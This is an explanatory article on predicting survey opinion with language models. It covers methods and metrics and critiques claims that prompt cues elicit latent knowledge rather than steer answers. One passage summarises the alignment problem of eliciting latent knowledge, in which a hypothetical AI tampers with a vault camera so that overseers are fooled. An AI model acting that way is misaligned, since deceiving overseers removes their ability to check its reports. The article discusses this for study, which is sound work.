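# Contextual prompts and latent knowledge in language models: opinion prediction and the risk of steering by framing

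## How language models are used to predict survey answers

In opinion prediction, a researcher gives a language model a survey question and treats its output as a forecast of how people would answer. The forecast depends a good deal on how the researcher words the request. Adding a short phrase that names the subject area, the year or the policies in force can change the forecast, and in some experiments has made it more accurate. One explanation is that the phrase helps the model use latent knowledge, meaning information that it stored during training but that does not show in its answer to the question alone. The worry is that the phrase merely pushes the forecast toward an answer the researcher had in mind.

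The practice goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real survey participants and compared its answers with theirs. This method, now known as silicon sampling, is appealing because surveys are slow and costly and response rates have been falling. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) lists three gaps that predictions might fill: answers that respondents skipped, years in which a survey left a question out, and questions that no survey has asked.

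### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. When the prompt ends in a multiple-choice question, a few of those tokens stand for the answer options, for instance the letters A, B and C. Ignoring all the other tokens leaves a probability for each option. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, write it this way:

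$$P_i = \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t_j}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the model's score for the token that labels option $i$, and $n$ is the number of options.

The scores depend on every word in the prompt. After "For breakfast she drank a cup of", most of the probability should fall on "coffee" and "tea". Adding "In Kyoto" at the front should make "tea" more likely and "coffee" less likely. The wording of a survey question affects the probabilities in the same way, but so do features with no bearing on public opinion. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of the answer options on US census questions, and the answers of many models moved toward an even split. Almost any change to the prompt can change a model's answers, so showing that a particular phrase does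 so is not very informative on its own.

### Predicting a person and predicting a population

Researchers set models two tasks. In the first, the model predicts one person's answer from a respondent profile, a description in the prompt of that person's traits, such as age, sex, income and politics. In the second, the model predicts a response distribution, the share of a population or subgroup that chooses each option.

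Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, wrote prompts for both tasks about the same groups. In one prompt, they asked the model to represent a single individual picked at random from a group, such as conservative white women living in the United States, and to return one score on the answer scale. In the other, they asked for the distribution of opinion in the same group, as a list of proportions that add up to 100.

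A researcher can add up many individual predictions to get a distribution, but getting individual answers from a predicted distribution is harder. Hou and Wang point out that a list of predicted shares contains no respondents until somebody decides how to draw them, and that even then it doesn't specify how one person's answers to different questions are related. Adding up predictions can also hide errors. If the simulated sample has the wrong mix of people and the model also mispredicts how each kind of person answers, the two errors can cancel in the national average while the differences between groups are still wrong.

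### Three ways to read off a prediction

Once the prompt is fixed, researchers can get a distribution of answers from the model in several ways. They can sample repeatedly, asking the same question many times and counting the answers. They can read the token probabilities directly, without sampling. Or they can ask the model to state percentages, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 55%".

The three methods often give different results, even with the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* by telling a model how likely a coin was to land heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to the token for heads was far from the number in the prompt. The figures were much closer when the model wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the percentage.

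The same pattern held for real opinions. Meister and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and surveyed distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4's distance was 0.550 using its token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Splitting the answers evenly among the options, without a model, scored 0.363, so only the token probabilities did worse than an even split. The usual reason is that token probabilities concentrate on one or two options, while human answers are more spread out. Rescaling the probabilities to flatten them reduced the distance to 0.273.

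Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to predict answers from 20 demographic groups to 84 policy questions in the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. For each question and group, they compared drawing 20 separate answers with asking once for the percentages. Asking for percentages gave results closer to the survey in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. Often all 20 separate answers were identical, which is a good forecast only when the group is close to unanimous. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the same lack of variety in travel choices. Single answers were concentrated on very few destinations, while one request for a distribution produced about 35.

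*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 32 million simulated answers from ten openly available models, eight variants of the methods above and four political surveys from the United States and Germany. For predicting individuals' answers, the best method overall was to have the model output a single answer while software blocked everything except the valid options. For predicting subgroup distributions, asking the model to state percentages worked consistently well. The researchers advise against using token probabilities for either purpose, partly because the results are sensitive to how the options are presented. When they reversed the option order or replaced the full answer texts with letters, the larger models' restricted answers mostly stayed the same (an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but answers read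 from the first token were much less consistent (0.27). Having the model write out its reasoning first did not consistently improve predictions.

These results concern models as their developers released them, and most of those models are now at least a generation old. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on about 70,000 subgroup results from past surveys and used their token probabilities as predictions. This reduced the distance to human answers by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives. For a model without this extra training, asking for percentages looks like the safer default. A phrase that shifts the token probabilities by ten points may not shift the stated percentages by the same amount.

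### Scoring a prediction

For the individual task the usual score is individual accuracy, the share of respondents whose own answer the model predicts correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of respondents, $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

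An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of adults in the United States. None beat a simple lookup by demographic group, which got 58.9% of answers right, and a standard statistical model got 62.2%. People don't always give the same answer twice, so 100% is not a sensible target either. Hou and Wang cite a study in which 1,052 Americans answered GSS questions twice and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Predictions from demographic profiles alone were right for 60.4% of answers, and adding each person's interview and survey responses raised that to 72.8%. Most of the shortfall with demographic profiles alone therefore seems to come from missing information about the person, which a phrase about the year or the policy setting can't supply.

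For the population task the score is a distributional error, the distance between the predicted and the surveyed response distribution. Two versions are common. Total variation adds up the gaps between predicted shares $p_k$ and surveyed shares $q_k$ over the $K$ options and halves the sum:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gives the plain reading: it is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match. It takes no account of how far they move. That is fine for a choice among parties, but it loses something when the options have an order. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, multiplies each share by the number of steps it has to travel. With ordered options one step apart, it reduces to comparing running totals:

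$$W(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the predicted and surveyed shares of people who chose option $k$ or any option before it.

In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people say the government spends too little on something, 30% say it spends about the right amount and 10% say it spends too much.

| Prediction | Too little | About right | Too much | Total variation | Wasserstein |
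|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many in the middle | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Too many at the far end | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Everyone at "too little" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In each of the top two rows, a fifth of the answers are misplaced, so total variation is the same. The running totals for the survey are 0.6 and 0.9. The prediction with too many people in the middle has running totals of 0.4 and 0.9, a total gap of 0.2. For the prediction with too many at the far end, they are 0.4 and 0.7, and the total gap doubles to 0.4 because the misplaced fifth is two steps from where it belongs instead of one. Some papers divide the result by the number of steps on the scale, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

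The bottom row shows why accuracy and distributional error should be reported separately. Predicting "too little" for every respondent is correct for 60% of individuals but gives a very inaccurate distribution. A model that assigned answers at random in the correct proportions would have a distributional error of about zero but be correct for only 46% of individuals (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three recent models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 GSS respondents. On a three-option question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, 43% of respondents had chosen the most confident option. The models predicted that option for between 5% and 28% of respondents and put most of the shortfall in the middle option. Huang and Lee then rewrote the prompt as a formal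 survey record. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised agreement with individual respondents, measured by a score that corrects for chance and penalises large misses more, but made the predicted distribution less accurate. The other two models did not show that split. A claim that a change of wording "improves accuracy" is therefore incomplete without the measure used, and probably the model.

As with accuracy, the realistic goal is an error slightly above zero, because even a random sample of a survey's own respondents differs from the full survey. On one set of US opinion questions, Suh and colleagues found that this difference was 0.031 in Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.178 for an even split among the options. Most prompted models in that study scored between 0.138 and 0.195, much nearer the even split. Current models can do far better when the prompt gives them more information. Imam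 reports a total variation of about 0.06 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on subgroups in European opinion surveys, but the prompt included the national result for the same question.

### What counts as a contextual cue

A contextual cue consists of words added to a prompt that name the setting of a question (its domain, time, place or policy) and do not describe the respondent. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, tried such cues on GSS questions about government spending. A plain prompt for their environmental question might run, in shortened form:

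> Is the United States spending too little, about the right amount, or too much on protecting the environment?

With their cue in front, it becomes:

> Considering the environmental policies of the United States in 2022, is the country spending too little, about the right amount, or too much on protecting the environment?

The cue contains no poll results and no description of the policies. If adding it makes the prediction more accurate, the improvement must come from something other than facts in the prompt, which is why cues raise the question of latent knowledge.

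A prompt can also include a respondent profile, worked examples or a retrieved document. A respondent profile describes who is answering. Suh and colleagues wrote the same profile as a question and answer, as a first-person sentence ("I currently reside in the South") and as an instruction to answer as if one lived there, and the format alone changed the error. A worked example is a question with its answer already filled in. Meister and colleagues supplied the five most similar questions with the group's real answers, which are direct evidence about that group. Worked examples can also bias the model toward the answers they show. In a travel survey, Zhao and colleagues found that one option made up 82% of a model's predictions when every example showed that option and 58% when none did. A retrieved document is text fetched from outside, such as a news report or an earlier poll, and it adds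 facts that the model may never have stored.

These categories overlap somewhat. A cue that also listed what a law requires would supply facts, as a document does. In Gong and colleagues' prompts, the words "living in the United States" both describe the respondent and name the place. The standard prompt in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments already had a background section with details such as the survey's year, region and domain. One study's plain prompt could count as a prompt with a cue in another study, so any reported gain from a cue is relative to a particular baseline wording.

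## The experiment on four government-spending questions

The claim that contextual cues activate latent knowledge in opinion prediction comes from a short test in a much larger paper. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from eleven public surveys to measure how well four language models could stand in for respondents. In the discussion after their main results, they added cues to four GSS questions about government spending, and the predictions of individual answers became more accurate on all four questions. They argue that the cue enables the model "to activate latent knowledge", which brings its predictions closer to reality.

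### The questions, the model and the cues

The GSS has asked Americans about government spending since 1973, in areas ranging from health to foreign aid (Smith and Son, 2019, *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*). The interviewer explains that the country faces many problems, none of them easy or cheap to solve, and then names them one at a time. For each, the respondent says whether the country is spending too much money on it, too little, or about the right amount. The GSS records "don't know" and refusals separately.

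Zhao and colleagues' test used four of these items from the 2022 survey. Their GSS names are natenvir (protecting the environment), natcity (the problems of big cities), natfare (welfare, a word that itself lowers support for the spending it describes) and natsoc (Social Security, the federal pension programme). In the cue test, the model predicted the answers to these four items, which in the main benchmark had been part of the information about each respondent that it used to predict other things.

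The main benchmark covered two versions of GPT and two of Llama, but Zhao and colleagues ran the cue test on only one, Llama 3.1-8B. Meta released this openly available model in 2024. It was small even then, with eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

The paper prints one cue in full, the phrase about "the environmental policies of the United States in 2022" quoted earlier. It describes the cues in general as explicit references to domains, timeframes or real-world policy frameworks. The environmental cue combines all three and also names the country. Because the test compared only the full cue with no cue, it can't show which part made the difference. The effect might have come entirely from the year, from the word "policies", or just from having a few extra words before the question.

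### How large the gains were

Zhao and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy of 6.67% to 23.62% across the four questions. A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting accuracy, so the increase in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. For example, going from 30% to 36% correct is a relative gain of 20% but an increase of only 6 percentage points.

The text doesn't give the starting accuracies. A bar chart shows them for each question, but without numbers on the bars, and its vertical axis is labelled from 0 to 50%. All the bars seem to lie near or below 50%, which is enough for an approximate upper limit. If $a$ is the accuracy with the cue and $r$ is the relative gain, then

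$$\text{gain in percentage points} = a \cdot \frac{r}{1+r}$$

| Accuracy with the cue | Smallest relative gain (6.67%) | Largest relative gain (23.62%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 9.6 points |

So the smallest improvement was probably no more than about 3 percentage points, and the largest no more than about 10.

Differences of that size are not unusual for this model. In the main benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran every individual-level test three times. When Llama 3.1-8B predicted answers to two GSS questions about working life without worked examples in the prompt, the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 percentage points on one question and 5.9 on the other. With worked examples, the figures were 12.2 and 3.4. The text on the cue test doesn't include this spread or the number of respondents whose answers the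 model predicted. If there were 100, an accuracy of 45% would have a standard error of about 5 points from sampling alone. With 1,000, it would be about 1.6.

Accuracy rose on all four questions, which is some evidence that the cue helped. If the cue had no effect and accuracy on each question were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in sixteen. But the questions share a format and possibly the same respondents, so they are not really independent trials.

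Other changes to the prompt affected Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy about as much as the rewording did. Adding worked examples to the two questions about working life reduced accuracy from 57.9% to 48.7% on one and from 41.5% to 33.9% on the other, even though the examples contained real respondents' answers. A change of up to ten points after a rewording is therefore not unusual for this model.

### What the plain prompt lacked

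How to interpret the gain also depends on what the prompt contained in the condition without a cue, which the chart labels only as without contextual information. In the main benchmark, the standard prompt was long. Zhao and colleagues print an example for the American National Election Studies, a survey about voting and politics. It opens with a paragraph on the survey and its topics, including immigration, impeachment and the coronavirus pandemic. It then gives the respondent's age, home ownership and income, followed by a list of what the person has done politically and how warmly they feel about various politicians. The prompt also includes the survey's name and year, 2020, an instruction to work as a sociologist and political scientist, and, at the end, strict instructions on the format of the answer.

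If the plain prompt in the spending test had a background section like this, it already stated that the data came from the United States in 2022. The question itself mentioned the environment, so the cue would have repeated the country, year and subject and added only the reference to policies. An improvement would then be hard to attribute to new information about the setting. It might instead come from the cue's position, since a phrase right next to the question can have more influence than a paragraph far above it, or from a push toward one of the answers.

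The other possibility is that the plain prompt had no background section, so the cue may have given the model its only information about the country and the year. That would make the gain easier to understand but less relevant in practice, because few researchers would leave out such basic details. The comparison would not show that a cue adds anything to a reasonably complete prompt.

It is also unclear what respondent profile the cue test used. For the GSS, the profile in the main benchmark included 15 background variables, among them age, sex, race, region, education, religion, income, occupation and political views. It also included the person's opinions about eight areas of spending, except the one the model had to predict. If the cue test kept this arrangement, the model was given up to seven of the respondent's other spending opinions when it predicted the eighth. Somebody who wants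 more spent on health, education and big cities probably wants more spent on the environment too, so an accuracy near or below 50% would be a poor result with that much evidence. It would be less surprising if the test used a shorter profile.

A prompt's background section can also fail to match its question. The printed example for a household energy survey describes the 2015 round, which covered about 5,600 households, but the model has to predict electricity use in 2020. A cue naming the right year could improve the score by correcting the prompt, without drawing out knowledge that a good plain prompt would have missed. Nothing indicates that the GSS prompt had this problem.

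Zhao and colleagues did not include a control that could separate these explanations. They describe no placebo cue (a phrase of similar length and form that should carry no relevant information) and no cue from the wrong domain, such as a reference to transport policy before the question about welfare. If either had raised accuracy as much, the reference to environmental policy in 2022 could hardly have been the cause.

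### How accuracy can rise without knowledge of individuals

The test results include individual accuracy but not the response distribution. This matters because a cue can raise accuracy by changing how often the model gives each answer overall, even if the model has no information about who holds which opinion.

Suppose that 65% of people say the government spends too little on something, 25% say about the right amount and 10% say too much. A model ignores the respondent profile completely and hands out the three answers at random, in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%. Its predictions match people's answers only by coincidence:

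$$0.65 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.42$$

The accuracy is 42%. Now a cue moves the model toward "too little", so that its proportions become 80%, 15% and 5%. It still ignores the profile. The same calculation gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5625$$

Accuracy has risen to 56.25%, a relative gain of 34%, which is larger than any gain in the spending test. The predicted distribution is no closer to the true shares, with a total variation distance of 0.15 both before and after. It used to have too few people at "too little" and now has too many.

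| Share of predictions (too little / about right / too much) | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 42% | 0.15 |
| 65 / 25 / 10, the true shares | 49.5% | 0 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 56.25% | 0.15 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 65% | 0.35 |

Accuracy increases all the way down the table, but the distributional error falls at first and then rises. Someone who looked only at accuracy would prefer the 80/15/5 model to one that matched the population's distribution exactly.

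In general, accuracy splits into two parts. Let $p_k$ be the share of predictions for option $k$ and $q_k$ the share of respondents who chose it. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k q_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

where $C_k$ is the covariance, across respondents, between the model predicting option $k$ and the person choosing it. It is positive when the model predicts that option more often for the people who chose it than for everybody else. The first sum depends only on the overall proportions. The second captures whether the model can tell respondents apart, and it was zero in the example above because the model ignored the profile.

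A contextual cue is the same for every respondent, so it contains no information about any individual. It can still increase the second sum by changing how the model uses the profile. For instance, a reminder of environmental policy might lead the model to give more weight to a person's political views, which divide Americans on the environment. That would fit the idea of latent knowledge fairly well. An increase in the first sum alone could also involve latent knowledge, if the model had stored something about national opinion and the cue brought it out, but a crude push toward the most popular answer would have the same effect. The relative gains in the spending test combine the two sums, which can't be separated without the predicted shares.

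In their main benchmark, Zhao and colleagues scored models on how closely they matched the distribution of answers to two other GSS spending questions, on education and crime. Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.68 on both, where higher is better. Reporting the same score with and without the cue would have shown whether the distribution improved as well.

### Compared with the most common answer

The obvious benchmark for accuracy is a rule that predicts the most common answer for every respondent. For the question on Social Security, the documentation page *natsoc* lists how many people chose each option in each survey year. In 2022, 2,213 said the country was spending too little, 1,051 said about the right amount and 161 said too much. Excluding "don't know" and missing answers, the unweighted shares are 64.6%, 30.7% and 4.7%, very close to the invented figures above.

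Answering "too little" for everybody would therefore have been right for about 65% of respondents. Guessing at random in the true national proportions, with no information about individuals, would have been right for 51% (0.646² + 0.307² + 0.047²). The chart suggests that Llama 3.1-8B was right for no more than about 50% on this question, even with the cue, so it seems to have done no better than random guessing in those proportions and about 15 points worse than answering "too little" for everybody.

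The figures are approximate. The documentation lists 3,544 respondents for 2022, while the paper lists 4,150 individuals in its GSS data, so the two sets are not identical. Zhao and colleagues may also have treated "don't know" differently. Even if every "don't know" counted as an incorrect prediction, the majority rule would still predict 62% of answers correctly.

For the other three questions, whether a model beats the fixed answer depends on how evenly opinion was divided. With three options, the most common answer accounts for at least a third of the valid responses, so the fixed answer can't do worse than about 33%. A model at or below 50% would lose to it on a question where more than half of the respondents agreed, but could win on a closely divided one. The paper doesn't report this baseline for any of the four questions. Its discussion of the main results compares the models with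 random choice, which is much easier to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found on the same survey that even a lookup by demographic group can outperform a language model.

On the Social Security question, including the year in a cue would not have changed the choice of a model trying to pick the most likely answer for 2022. "Too little" was the most common answer in all 25 years listed from 1984 to 2024, though in 1993 it was barely ahead of "about right", by 693 people to 686.

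The year matters more for the distribution. The share saying "too little" was 46% in 1993, 57% in 2021 and 65% in 2022, although some of the latest jump may come from changes in how the GSS conducted its interviews. A forecaster who reused the 2021 percentages for 2022 would have had a total variation of 0.075. This baseline requires no model, yet it would be hard for any model to beat, with or without a cue. Predicted shares are also a better test than individual accuracy of whether "in 2022" brings out knowledge specific to 2022.

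If we suppose again that the model ignores the profile, its predictions would have to shift substantially to produce gains like those in the paper. In the real Social Security responses, 64.6% of people answered "too little" and 30.7% answered "about right", so each percentage point of predictions that moves from "about right" to "too little" adds about a third of a point to accuracy. A gain of 9.6 points would require moving 28% of the predictions from "about right", or 16% from "too much", which hardly anybody chose. A gain of 3.1 points would require moving 9% or 5%. Such shifts are not implausible for a small model, given that one-sided worked examples moved the answers by about 25 points in the same paper's travel survey.

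### Prompts with real population statistics

Zhao and colleagues ran a second test of context, this time on all four models. Each model had to generate a whole synthetic dataset, row by row, without being given individual profiles. The dataset's distributions were supposed to resemble those of a real survey. In one condition, the prompt described the survey and asked for realistic data based on general knowledge. In the other, it also included real statistics about the population.

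For the energy survey, these statistics were the shares of people by sex, age group, employment status and state. According to the prompt, for example, 54.08% of respondents were women and 47.06% worked full time. The model then had to predict each household's electricity use and energy costs. For the GSS, the prompt gave the distribution of opinion on military, crime and education spending, and the model had to predict opinions on the environment, health and big cities. Two of these questions were also in the cue test.

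The score starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \left(\log p_k - \log q_k\right)$$

As before, $p_k$ is the predicted share for option $k$ and $q_k$ is the real share. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the model predicts a large share for an option that few real people chose. Zhao and colleagues convert the divergence into a score that rises as the divergence falls. The table shows the relative change in this score when the prompt included the statistics.

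| Survey | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.0-8B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | +3.16% | +0.98% | +5.73% | +1.22% |
| Use of a video app (Trell) | −6.67% | +8.68% | +8.95% | +7.57% |
| Young people's tastes (YPS) | −0.16% | +0.04% | +2.89% | +1.35% |
| Household energy (RECS) | +44.51% | +5.12% | +0.30% | −3.81% |

GPT-4 Turbo improved on all four surveys, and 13 of the 16 combinations improved. Llama 3.1-8B, the model from the cue test, had the least consistent results. It improved by 44.5% on the energy survey but did worse on two others.

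That large gain started from a very low score. Without the statistics, Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.383 on the energy survey, while the other three models scored between 0.560 and 0.638. With the statistics, it scored 0.553, still below what each of the others scored without them. The Llama models also often failed to produce usable data, either producing fewer rows than requested or writing a description instead of a table. Their failure rates ranged from 15% to 58%, and the scores reflect only the usable output.

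On the GSS, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.650 to 0.701 for the environment, from 0.652 to 0.696 for health and from 0.646 to 0.662 for big cities. Llama 3.1-8B also improved on all three, though only from 0.654 to 0.659 on big cities. Of the other two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse only on the environment and Llama 3.0-8B only on big cities. These changes are not comparable with the gains in the cue test, because accuracy and the divergence score are on different scales.

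The smallest changes, such as gains of 0.04% and 0.30%, probably mean nothing. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this test, reasoning that each run already contained many batches of generated data. Many batches make the distribution from one run more stable, but they don't show how much a second run would have differed. The item-by-item results for the young people's survey also seem to contain an error. The figures for the two conditions are practically identical, and both sets average to the score for the prompts with statistics. The correct figures for the prompts without statistics appear to be missing, so the overall gains on that survey can't be traced to particular questions.

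The paper attributes this second result, like the first, to "latent knowledge activation". But the first test's cue about environmental policy contained no data, whereas these prompts included measurements of the population in question. For the GSS, they showed how the same public had answered similar questions on the same three-option scale. A model could improve just by making its answers on the environment more like the distributions in the prompt.

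The model may still have used some stored knowledge. The percentages for education spending don't state what people think about the environment, so the model had to estimate how closely the two are related. The energy survey depended more on such knowledge, since turning shares of age groups and states into electricity bills requires some knowledge of households. The test measures the combined effect of the new facts and the model's use of them. It supports the practical advice that real statistics usually help, especially with a stronger model, but offers little support for the idea that a phrase without statistics works the same way.

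### From four questions to a general recommendation

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Zhao and colleagues used the cue test to call for a "paradigm shift" in which researchers would treat context "not as an optional add-on, but as a necessary component" of high-stakes applications. They proposed that the cue works by overriding shallow pattern matching and by activating domain-specific knowledge.

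A later revision reports the same gains and mechanisms but drops the reference to high-stakes use. It recommends that practitioners include a cue whenever they know the survey's domain. This recommendation is more modest about the stakes but broader in scope, since it presents such prompting as a "broadly applicable strategy" regardless of the task. The revision still describes context as a critical requirement for survey simulation. The evidence for these claims is one model's answers to four similarly worded questions from one survey in one year.

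Zhao and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the revision. They present the benchmark as a tool for diagnosis and exploration that should not replace collecting data from people, and they warn that readers could mistake generated answers for real ones. They also note that they measured statistical similarity and did not examine behavioural fidelity or construct validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture). A higher score on the cue test therefore doesn't establish that the model understood the policy issue any better, which the claims about activated knowledge and "contextually grounded reasoning systems" would require.

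Results from a single small model may not carry over to others. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary Llama models with versions that had received further training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. The task was to predict how much young people liked four kinds of film. The extra training improved the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model by 40.6% in relative terms but reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model by 22.9%.

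No published replication of the spending test appears to exist, either on Llama 3.1-8B or on a current model. The closest later work is a broader benchmark, *SocioBench* (2025), which uses more than 480,000 respondent records from the International Social Survey Programme, a yearly survey that runs in over 30 countries. Models predicted individuals' answers correctly only 30 to 40% of the time, and the results differed significantly between subject areas and demographic groups. This suggests that the low accuracies in the spending test were not peculiar to its four American questions, but the benchmark was not designed to repeat the comparison with and without a cue.

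Llama 3.1-8B is now more than two years old and far behind the models researchers use today. A stronger model might gain less from the same cue, because it would already infer the country and year from the rest of the prompt. Or it might respond more strongly, because it has more information about the policies the cue mentions or is more likely to treat the phrase as a hint about the expected answer. Rerunning the four questions would take little compute, and the GSS has since published its 2024 answers. On Social Security, 63% of respondents that year said "too little", so the majority rule would again be hard to beat.

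## What it means for a prompt to elicit latent knowledge

The claim that a cue activated latent knowledge implies that the model's weights already held some information and that its answer to the plain prompt did not show it. Either part of this claim can be false. The cue may have supplied the information, or it may have changed the answers without adding or uncovering any.

### Facts about what people think

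The knowledge at issue is about other people's opinions. The number of GSS respondents who said in 2022 that the country was spending too little on Social Security is a fact that a model can store, lack or have wrong. Whether the country *should* spend more is a separate question, which training may have inclined the model to answer one way. A cue can shift that inclination without making the model's predictions about the public any better informed.

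A model could hold the relevant information in different forms. It might have memorised a published percentage. It might have picked up a rough picture of who holds which view from arguments about pensions in its training text. Or it might know only general facts, such as who receives a pension, and work out the likely answer from those. If no survey has asked the question, the model has no published percentage to memorise and can only draw on a rough picture or general facts.

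*Polling Latent Opinions* (Feldman, Foulds and colleagues, 2022) was early to use the phrase "latent knowledge" for what a population thinks. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models further on Yelp reviews of American restaurants and treated the output as a poll of the reviewers. The star ratings in one model's generated reviews had almost the same distribution as the real ones (a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2 without the extra training). But when the prompt was "No vegetarian options", the generated reviews were generally positive, although real reviews with that phrase were largely negative. The researchers had to open with three sentences of complaint to get overwhelmingly one-star reviews, which more or less put the answer in the prompt. The output would look the same whether the model had never stored how reviewers felt about such restaurants or had stored it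 and failed to use it.

### The alignment problem of the same name

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is also the name of a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen.

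The researchers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people can check. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the model has worked out gives the same answers as one that simulates what a person would conclude from the video. Training could produce either, and the two differ only when the video fools people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

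Survey prediction doesn't have this difficulty. The model may fail to use its stored knowledge for ordinary reasons, such as an ambiguous question. Researchers can also check its answer against the survey, whereas in the vault example they have no correct answers to check against in the cases that matter. Evidence that a cue improves survey forecasts is therefore not evidence that a model would truthfully report tampering.

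### Eliciting, supplying and steering

A cue elicits latent knowledge when it gets the model to use information the model already has. It supplies information when the cue itself contains the information and the model repeats it or reasons from it. It steers the model when it moves the answers in a direction set by the cue, regardless of what the surveyed people think.

One way to distinguish eliciting from steering is to imagine that public opinion had been the opposite and that the model had learned from text written in that world. A cue that elicits latent knowledge would then move the predictions the other way, because the model would have stored different information, while a cue that steers would still move them the same way as before.

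A cue can do more than one of these things at once. Steering can raise accuracy when it happens to favor the most common answer, but the same steering would lower accuracy on a question where most people chose the opposite answer.

How much a cue supplies is a matter of degree:

| Cue | What it states | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| "Considering the environmental policies of the United States in 2022" | The country, year and subject | What the policies were and what people thought of them |
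| "Now that Congress has passed the Inflation Reduction Act" | That a particular law exists | What the law does and how the public saw it |
| "AI-driven layoff spike fuels job insecurity" | An event and the public's reaction to it | How strong the reaction was and which answers it led to |
| "In 2021, 57% said the country spent too little on Social Security" | Nearly the whole answer | What changed after 2021 |

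The cue that names only a domain and a year contains almost no information about opinion. It could still steer the model's prediction, since mentioning environmental policies may suggest a speaker who cares about the environment.

Naming a law in the prompt gives the model slightly more information. The Inflation Reduction Act, passed in 2022, put a great deal of money into clean energy. A model trained on this fact could predict that people now thought spending was about right, or that they wanted more and the law reflected that demand. Because the name alone doesn't determine which way the predictions should move, a move toward the survey's figures would be reasonable evidence that the prompt elicited latent knowledge. But the researcher chose which law to mention, and a law that weakened pollution rules might have moved the predictions differently.

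The line about layoffs comes from *MindVote* (2025), a benchmark of 3,918 polls from the social media sites Reddit and Weibo. Each poll is annotated by hand with background on the platform, the topic and the events of the time. This line states both an event and a public mood. If the poll asked whether people worry about losing their jobs to AI, anyone could guess the likely answer from the line without knowing anything about Reddit's users.

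When a prompt includes real percentages, an improved forecast is weak evidence of latent knowledge because copying can explain it. Suppose a model's forecast for Social Security in 2022 has an error of 0.20, measured by total variation, with the plain prompt, and the researcher adds the full 2021 results. Repeating those results unchanged gives an error of 0.075, so the model needs no latent knowledge to improve that much. Only an error below 0.075 would suggest that the model had added information, such as that support for spending had risen. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' prompts with population statistics.

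### The earlier debate over factual probing

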